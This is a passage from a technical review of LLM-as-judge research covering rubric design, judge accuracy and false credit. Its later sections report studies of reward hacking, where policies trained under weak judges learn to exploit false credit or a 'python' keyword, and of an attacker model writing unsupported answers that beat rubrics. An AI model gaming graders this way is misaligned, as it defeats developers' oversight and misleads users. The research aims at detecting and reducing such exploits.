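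These lists were generic, so the RAGTruth figures don't show that question-specific criteria would have been as harsh. But the rubrics generated for the security reports were specific to each system, and they were even harsher.

### How small errors add up, and how accuracy hides them

Under all-must-pass, every added criterion is another chance to fail a good answer. If criterion $j$ correctly passes a share $p_j$ of good answers and the mistakes are independent, the share of good answers that pass all $k$ criteria is

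$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_j$$

Suppose an answer must pass all ten criteria in a rubric, and each criterion wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If those mistakes are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good answers pass, although each criterion looks fine on its own. With twenty criteria, 36% would pass. If the criteria all failed the same answers, 95% would still pass, so the damage depends on how much the mistakes overlap. They overlapped little in the security experiments, where multiplying the criteria's pass rates for each system predicted the actual result to within 2 points for all 12 rubric versions that Asgari and colleagues checked.

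A weighted sum is more forgiving. With ten equally weighted criteria and the same error rate, a good answer would lose 5% of its score on average. A looser pass rule also helps. With another generated rubric, which had about eight criteria per system, 5.6% of correct reports passed when they had to meet every criterion, and 69.4% passed when they could miss one. However, the looser rule also passes a flawed report if only one criterion catches the flaw.

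A developer might not notice any of this, because people often test judges on sets made mostly of planted errors. Let $f$ be the share of flawed answers in the test set, $c$ the share of those that the judge catches and $p$ the share of correct answers that it passes. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,c + (1-f)\,p$$

On a larger set of 108 reports, that generated rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The hand-written rubric caught 83.3% and passed 97.2%. If 90% of a test set were flawed, the generated rubric's accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.986 + 0.1 × 0.056, or 89%, compared with 85% for the hand-written rubric. With equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, the generated rubric's accuracy would be 52% and the hand-written rubric's 90%. A judge that failed every report would get 90% on the mostly flawed set, so a developer needs to see both the share of flawed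 reports caught and the share of correct reports passed.

### Who writes the rubric

The worst results come from rubrics that a model wrote without seeing any answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests such rubrics on JudgeBench, where judges must pick the better of two answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and then judged with them.

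| Rubric given to GPT-4o | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Accuracy on PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Written from samples, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The rubric written from the question alone did worse than guessing, which would get 50%. Ties may explain part of this, as they did with Dhole's coarser criteria. The score of an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, fell in the same way on JudgeBench, from 57.4% to 41.5%.

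Sample answers helped the rubric writer see how real answers differ. A model then split any criterion that more than two of the eight samples met, and removed criteria that overlapped or that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and the final scoring gave less weight to criteria that tended to be met or missed together.

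Some of the gain may have come from the sample answers themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four of the eight, and if it solved problems that GPT-4o couldn't, the samples may have worked partly as reference answers. Without refinement, the samples didn't help Llama on JudgeBench. Its accuracy was 56.0%, slightly lower than with no rubric.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far generated rubrics fall short of human ones. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and had experts write short yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Seven judge models then chose the better answer in each pair. The judges were right 38.8% to 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 46.7% to 60.4% with criteria they had written themselves, and 73.4% to 85.3% with the experts' criteria. Each judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts'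 criteria than with its own. The gap was no smaller for GPT-5.1 (28.3 points) than for GPT-4o mini (26.7).

The rubric-free scores are low partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for complicated instructions, faulty reasoning and rejected answers that made a better first impression, for example by being at least 1.5 times as long or sounding more confident. A rubric would probably help less on ordinary pairs. The choice of pairs is less likely to explain the gap between human and generated criteria, since both were applied to the same pairs.

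One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria rewarded an answer that pointed out the missing rate and asked for it. The generated criteria checked the calculation, so an answer that assumed 3% won. Such mismatches were common. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts' criteria.

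Generating more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o mini, which scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two human criteria, picked at random from the full list, and 85.3% with eight.

Shen and colleagues found that a model's own rubric lowered accuracy. In *RubricBench*, however, all seven judges improved with their own rubrics, DeepSeek V3.2 by 19 points and the other six by less than 7. The results may differ because of the choice of questions. When a judge compares a polished but misguided answer with a plain one, even mediocre criteria can direct its attention to the request. On a hard mathematics problem, a rubric written from the question alone can't show which answer is right unless the model that wrote it could solve the problem.

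### When lawyers compared whole answers

The strongest evidence for grading without a rubric comes from legal work. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess answers to 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate in depth, precision, judgment and other qualities. Each lawyer scored the three answers with an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs without a rubric on others.

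The comparisons recovered the intended order much better. Lawyers preferred the higher-quality version 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put it ahead in 54.2% of pairs, with ties counted as half. When the researchers combined each task's judgments, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. This measure exaggerates the contrast a little because, with only three versions to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, while scoring one answer with the rubric took 4.7.

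All eight model judges that the researchers tested also picked the better version more often in a direct comparison than through rubric scores. GPT-5.4 awarded more points to better answers for meeting criteria, but it also deducted more from them for faults, which cancelled the gain.

The rubrics mostly did not distinguish the versions. When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics existed before the experiment and were not designed to measure the qualities that the researchers varied. Criteria about depth of analysis or the handling of ambiguity might have distinguished the versions better.

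Length is a bigger problem, because the better versions were usually longer and readers may favour longer text for its own sake. The researchers regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to make it the longer one, then asked lawyers to judge again. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If that held for every pair, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. But a thorough legal answer often has to be longer, so removing everything associated with length would also remove some real differences in quality.

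Many pairs in *RubricBench* contain a worse answer that is longer or more polished, which penalises a judge that goes by overall impression. In *JudgmentBench*, the better answer is usually longer, which rewards such a judge. A developer deciding whether to use a rubric for a new task should first check whether longer answers to it tend to be better.

The kind of task probably also matters. On logic-driven problems, *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) found that judging by several explicit criteria worked better than giving one overall verdict. The steps of a correct proof are easier to list than the qualities that make a brief persuasive.

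### How much structure a judge needs

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), a study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, tested whether more elaborate ways of using a rubric improve grading. It compared five methods. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. The second graded each rubric item in a separate model call. The third had a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and the fourth had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. The fifth used the software DSPy to adjust the prompt repeatedly against synthetic examples.

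The table shows GPT-4.1's errors, measured as the average distance between its scores and the experts' scores, as a fraction of the scale. The researchers used either separate items or subcriteria on each dataset, but not both.

| Method | School essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one call | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
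| One item per call | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Weighted subcriteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt tuned by DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every set of answers. On the essays and biology answers, some alternatives did about as well. On the replies to harmful requests, every alternative had at least twice its error. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned methods fitted the synthetic examples too closely.

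Weaker judges were sometimes more accurate when they graded one rubric item at a time. On the 48 biology answers, where a rubric had up to 22 items, this lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148. With so few answers, the second difference could easily be chance.

RAND's headline result, that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects differences between models, because the baselines were older or smaller models given the same single-rubric prompt. The table above is better evidence about methods. The experiment supports keeping rubrics simple, but all five methods used a rubric, so it did not test grading without one.

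Other work also suggests that it often matters little whether a judge reads criteria together or separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a clear difference in accuracy for only four combinations of judge and dataset. When a judge reads criteria together, though, its verdict on one can change with the others in the prompt, which *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. The effect was small in Asgari and colleagues' security experiments. Moving a criterion between shorter and longer lists changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the verdicts on it, about as many as rerunning the same list.

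Model graders agree less with human graders when they have to give finer verdicts. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short answers to science questions, with a reference answer and marking guidelines in the prompt. It matched the human label 76% of the time when the only labels were correct and incorrect, but 57% of the time with five labels, including partially correct, contradictory and irrelevant. Some drop is inevitable because more labels create more ways to be wrong, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

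The judge was generally more lenient than people and often labeled irrelevant answers partially correct. The researchers ran it ten times on each answer. With five labels, the grades that a bare majority of runs agreed on were right 59.3% of the time. Requiring near-unanimous agreement raised this to 64.1%, but people then had to grade nearly half the answers.

This study kept the questions and answers the same and increased only the number of labels. It therefore supports using yes-or-no criteria rather than long scales, at least with a judge of this strength, but it doesn't show that a rubric should have fewer criteria. Lin's judges agreed closely on multi-level criteria, but only with one another.

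### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine a rubric with holistic judgment is to write the criteria as a paragraph and have the grader give the answer one overall verdict. Another way is to add an open criterion that covers anything important the rubric's author didn't foresee.

Asgari and colleagues tested an open criterion with 12 reports that omitted a real security problem. The rubrics' writers and revisers never saw the version of the inventory that listed this problem. Grading with the hand-written rubric caught none of the omissions. The researchers then gave Opus 36 reports labelled pass or fail and asked it to revise its own overly strict rubric. The revised rubric treated advice on fixes as optional and added the question "does the report mention every other real weakness in the inventory?" With it, Sonnet and Opus caught all 12 omissions and Haiku caught 11, although four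 of those reports were among the labelled examples. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

An open criterion leaves part of the decision to the judge, so it works best when the judge has a source to search, which here was the inventory. For a medical question with no source attached, the judge would need enough medical knowledge to notice what was missing. A model asked to tidy up the rubric may also delete an open criterion as too vague, as Opus did in nearly every system.

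A third approach uses criteria only when the judge seems unsure. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having judges compare two answers ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. If the votes were split beyond a set threshold, the judge compared the answers again with a checklist. Across six kinds of checklist and eight judges, this made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 cases. It made no significant difference when judges scored single answers. The method can't correct consistent errors, such as Sonnet passing every report with a missed problem, because the judge gets the checklist only when its votes are split.

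*Open Rubric System* (2026) instead has a model derive criteria from the differences between two answers, guided by general principles. The judge then compares the answers on each criterion in turn. This should reduce the ties that made the legal rubrics so uninformative, but because each pair gets a new rubric, there is no common scale for scoring many models.

The most developed combination of the two approaches is a judge that learns when to ignore its rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first showed how much rubric quality matters to small models. On 300 difficult pairs, Qwen3-8B chose the better answer 61.0% of the time without a rubric and 62.4% with a random one written by the untrained model. Its accuracy was 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly and 49.3% with those GPT-5 rated poorly. Some of that gap comes from the rating method, because GPT-5's ratings depended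 partly on whether a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

To train C2, they needed examples of helpful and misleading rubrics, but they only had pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. They measured how each rubric $r$ changed the judge's probabilities:

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{preferred}\mid r) - \log p(\text{rejected}\mid r)$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the judge favors the right answer. Let $m(r)$ be the margin with rubric $r$ and $m_\emptyset$ the margin without a rubric. A rubric counts as helpful if $m(r)$ is greater than both 0 and $m_\emptyset$, and as misleading if $m(r)$ is less than both.

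Suppose a judge without a rubric gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.6, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8, and the margin to 1.39, is helpful. One that lowers the probability to 0.3, and the margin to −0.85, is misleading. A rubric that lowers the probability to 0.55 is neither, because the judge is less confident but still favors the preferred answer.

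For each training pair, the model wrote 16 rubrics, and the researchers kept the most helpful and the most misleading. One copy of the model learned to write rubrics like the helpful ones. A second copy, the judge, learned to choose the better answer and to label the rubric as helpful or misleading. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it compares the answers again without the rubric.

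Qwen3-8B trained with C2 was right 78.5% of the time on average across four tests, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. The largest gain was on RM-Bench, which controls for length and formatting, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. C2 also matched the 78.4% that the ordinary judge achieved with rubrics from a model four times as large. For the weaker Tulu 3 8B, C2 raised the average only from 55.0% to 58.3%, while a larger model's rubrics raised it to 70.4%.

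C2 mainly helps by protecting against bad rubrics. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. Tulu did slightly worse with C2 when most rubrics were good, perhaps because it rejected some useful ones. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as one ordinary judgment, but the ordinary judge was still about 2 points behind when it used as many tokens on repeated votes.

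Taken together, the comparisons favour the following choices:

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Experts can name the facts or omissions that matter | Rubric |
| Weak answers tend to be longer or more polished than good ones | Rubric, preferably written by people |
| A model wrote the criteria from the question alone and nobody has tested them | No rubric, or a judge trained to reject bad ones |
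| Quality depends on depth or persuasiveness, and two answers are available | Rubric-free comparison, with a check for length bias |
| Good answers need reasonable inferences that strict criteria would fail | Overall verdict on the criteria as a paragraph |
| The judge has a full source, but the rubric may not cover everything in it | Rubric with an open criterion |

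## Why judges credit unsupported claims that match a criterion

A rubric score can be too high for two reasons. The judge may give false credit by marking a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it. Or the answer may contain an unsupported claim that does meet the criterion as written, so the judge applies the rubric correctly and still awards points for something invented.

The warfarin rubric gives five points for stating the bleeding risk. Suppose answer C tells the patient that "a 2019 trial of 3,000 people in Oslo" found that ibuprofen tripled serious bleeding in people on warfarin. The trial is made up, but the answer does state the bleeding risk, so a careful judge awards the five points, just as it would to an answer that explained the risk honestly. Answer D says only that ibuprofen "can be hard on the stomach" and that people on warfarin should take care. A judge that awards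 D the five points because it seems to hint at bleeding gives false credit, since D never states the risk.

A more careful judge would take the points away from D but not from C. No criterion concerns whether a cited trial exists, and most rubrics put most of their weight on what an answer should contain.

### How often judges give false credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured false credit on answers from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. It treated a judge's verdict as correct if the verdict matched the majority vote of a reference panel of three frontier models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, missed credit means the judge rejected a criterion that the panel accepted.

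| Judge | Medical: false credit | Medical: missed credit | Science: false credit | Science: missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the problem. By the panel's count, Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers met only about a quarter of the criteria by weight, so roughly 25 out of 100 criteria are met. GPT-4o mini misses about 7 of those and wrongly credits about 10 others. That makes about 28 credits, more than a third of them false. By the same rough calculation, 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's credits are false.

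Every judge in the table gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checking in training, found that model judges generally lean towards accepting answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some models lean the other way, such as a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

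The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a different set of answers and rubrics. Measured against the experts, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the cheap judges, at 0.80. GPT-4o mini was clearly worse, at about 0.75. Some of the errors in GPT-OSS-120B's row may therefore be the panel's.

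Panel members also agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be among independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### What training does to false credit

To measure how far a model learns to exploit false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they tested the model on 300 held-out questions per field and looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous test.

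Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k R_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test question. $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge newly credited it and 0 if not, and $R_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 if not. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one panel member had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure is conservative.

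Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

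Part of the rise could be noise. Once a model has learned most of what it can, it meets few new criteria through real improvement, so verdicts that flip at random make up more of the new credits. But the model's HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, suggest that its answers got worse. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 at step 350 and were still 0.316 at step 450. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could differ in another.

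Why does a judge with a 10% false-credit rate do so much damage? Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a judge accepts bad answers at random with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects good ones at random with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward is $1-\rho^-$ for a good answer and $\rho^+$ for a bad one, so the difference that training can learn from is

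$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The model learns more slowly, but still in the right direction. In one cited experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

This reasoning fails if the model can trigger the error. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A judge that credits hints as if they were statements can be exploited in a similar way, although the exploit is harder to spot.

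### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four training runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the judge's explanation and the panel's objections, then wrote a sentence on why the judge had accepted the answer. The researchers grouped these explanations into three types, and a smaller model assigned each case to a type. The warfarin examples in the table are invented.

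| Type of false credit | Share | Warfarin example |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the bleeding risk and its cause; the answer gives only the risk. |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the bleeding risk; the answer says only to "take care". |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires paracetamol as the alternative; the answer says that other painkillers exist. |

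In most of the compound cases, the answer met one of two required conditions and the judge overlooked the other. This happened even though the grading prompt explicitly told judges to reject a criterion if any part was missing.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also barely changed between fields or during training. This suggests that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. Models did all the sorting of errors into types, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

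### Accuracy on single criteria

Human labels make it possible to check judges without relying on a panel of models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 pairs, each made up of one criterion and one long output. The outputs were research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and coding agents' logs, averaging about 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

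The researchers tested 18 judges and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. The best judges scored 94.7% on reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 89.4% on coding logs (GPT-5.4). The human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on reports, barely above the 50% a judge would get by crediting everything.

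Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error in frontier judges. Some judgments accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The same judge could err in either direction, as GPT-5.4 did when it was too strict on coding logs and too lenient on reports.

Accuracy falls sharply on criteria that judges dispute. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied criteria about whether an answer follows its instructions. Four judges marked all the criteria, and the researchers dropped those on which the judges agreed. The judges then re-marked each remaining criterion separately. The 2,034 criteria they now agreed on became the easy set. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' arguments about the rest, and the 1,452 on which these two models agreed became the hard set.

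GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. The highest score was 84.8%, from o3, which had helped to create the labels. These figures don't describe everyday grading because the researchers had removed the criteria on which all judges immediately agreed. The labels are also imperfect, as people agreed with only 85.0% of them in a sample of 160.

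Other researchers deliberately damage an answer or a criterion and check whether the verdict changes. The *RubricRobustness* tool takes answers that a judge has already scored and reverses statements, removes content or adds irrelevant text. Its developers tested one widely used grading system for medical questions and one for general questions. Both reliably lowered the score for reversed statements but often failed to penalise padding. Failing to penalise padding does not necessarily mean that the judge gave false credit, because an answer with three irrelevant paragraphs can still include everything the criteria require, and the judge can deduct points only if some criterion covers relevance.

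A small judge model may not change its verdict even when the answer or the criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) sampled HealthBench criteria and had a model write one answer that met each criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answers fixed and reversed the criteria, the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the altered texts, and some may not have been true opposites, but a great many pairs would have to be faulty to explain failure rates this high.

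Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer. The classifier beat chance on both medical and research questions, and some of its scores exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording of the criteria, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. Most medical answers advise seeing a doctor, for example, and few name a specific second-line drug. The reversal tests are better evidence that the judge wasn't reading carefully, but their results apply to a model far weaker than the judges that large benchmarks use.

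### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

Accurate verdicts don't help if the criteria reward an invented claim. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. An honest answer has to point out the gap or conflict in the evidence.

In one case, the question asked for a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence for patients in hospital. Claude Sonnet mistakenly treated the lack of trials as evidence of no effect and wrote a rubric that gave 20 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention. The rubric gave another 30 points for stating one number without expressing doubt. The judge followed the rubric, so an answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out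 of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The full test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, with no hint that the question is unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, compares the attacker's answer with a list of claims that the documents do and don't permit.

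The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer makes a forbidden claim and scores at least as high as the honest answer. On 150 of the questions, it succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. Claude Opus 5's rubrics were the most robust and GPT-5.4 mini's were the least robust. On a harder set of 45 questions, the range was 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues selected those questions because rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed on them.

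Adding explicit safety guidance to the rubric-writing prompt did not close the gap. Rubrics that followed the list of permitted claims withstood every attack on the hard set. That result was likely, since the checker used the same list, but it shows that the attacker had no general way to beat the judge.

The success rates depend heavily on the checker. For one model's 45 rubrics, with the answers and scores held fixed, the success rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the checker's configuration. The other two configurations also flagged all 15 answers that the strictest one flagged, so the failures are probably real, but their frequency is uncertain. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a model under training normally can't and has to find the same weakness by trial and error.

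### Reducing false credit

Compound criteria can be split to reduce false credits. "States the bleeding risk and explains its cause" might become one criterion worth three points and another worth two, so an answer that gives only the risk gets three. By Mahmoud and colleagues' classification, splitting could remove at most 36% of false credits. It would probably remove fewer, because frontier judges still accepted partial evidence even after Peng and colleagues had discarded criteria that combined independent conditions. A single condition, such as "compares the two drugs", can also be only partly met.

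Reviewers may not notice compound criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, introduced faults into 60 expert rubrics and scored the results on measures such as relevance to the task. Merging criteria raised a rubric's relevance score, so anyone who selected rubrics by that score would favour the compound versions.

Requiring judges to quote the answer is meant to stop them from crediting content it never states. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed a method called Rulers that first turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the answer. Where possible, a program checks that the cited text appears there. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the judge's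 marks to the human scale.

With GPT-4o as the judge, Rulers reached an agreement of 0.71 with human scores on student essays, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods. The measure corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Results on summaries were less consistent. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, Rulers scored 0.21 and an ordinary checklist scored 0.26.

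The comparison favors Rulers because the other methods didn't get the final conversion to the human scale. Hong and colleagues report that further controls rule out the conversion as the only cause of the gain, but these headline figures don't show how much of it comes from quotations. Requiring the judge to quote the answer would help with answer D, which has no sentence about bleeding to quote, but not with answer C, which does contain the sentence about the Oslo trial.

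Stronger judges reduce all three types of false credit, as the sevenfold difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B shows, but they don't solve the problem of unsupported claims that meet the criterion.

Changes to the grading procedure can help a weaker judge, but they need testing, because a stricter prompt can reduce false credit while making the judge miss criteria that the answer meets. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that required an answer to satisfy each criterion explicitly and completely. On coding logs, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, it lowered the accuracy of four of the six judges.

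They also found that repeated votes by one judge helped, with most of the gain from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Adding judges from other developers might, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16.1% of their errors on reports. That is still more than the overlap of under 10% expected if judges this accurate made errors independently.

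### Hiding criteria during training

A developer can also make false credit harder to exploit without improving the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed some criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all 16 answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable, and they always tested the model with the full rubric.

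The idea is that a trick for satisfying one criterion no longer pays off every time. Suppose an answer leads the average of its group by $w_k\delta_k$ points on criterion $k$, and each criterion has a probability $f$ of being removed, independently of the others. The lead that remains has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose $f = 0.5$ and two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. Both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the training signal is noisier for the answer that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

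They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as a stronger judge for testing. The table shows the average score the stronger judge gave late in training, as a percentage. The figure in brackets is the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini credited and the stronger judge rejected.

| Model size and field | All criteria kept | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
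|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 (40.4%) | 29.2 (38.9%) | 30.1 (37.2%) |
| 8B, science | 50.4 (37.3%) | 56.8 (29.8%) | 57.4 (29.5%) |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 (47.1%) | 23.9 (45.9%) | 26.2 (41.2%) |
| 4B, science | 41.6 (46.7%) | 47.0 (40.3%) | 43.7 (43.4%) |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 (57.6%) | 18.0 (53.2%) | 16.3 (55.3%) |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 (48.3%) | 36.8 (45.4%) | 37.8 (44.1%) |

Removing criteria reduced false credit in every case, but judges still gave false credit on at least 29% of all criteria. The gains on science questions were substantial. Some of the gains on medical questions were small enough that they could be due to chance, since each condition was run only once. The 8B medical model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria removed than with none removed.

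Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because a trick can still earn credit through the remaining copy. If each of two duplicates has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing them together raises the chance that both are gone to 50%, and in the experiments it further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

Dropout mainly slowed the decline late in training. The 8B medical model's best score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 when dropout removed half the criteria. A developer who knew when to stop training could therefore do about as well without dropout.

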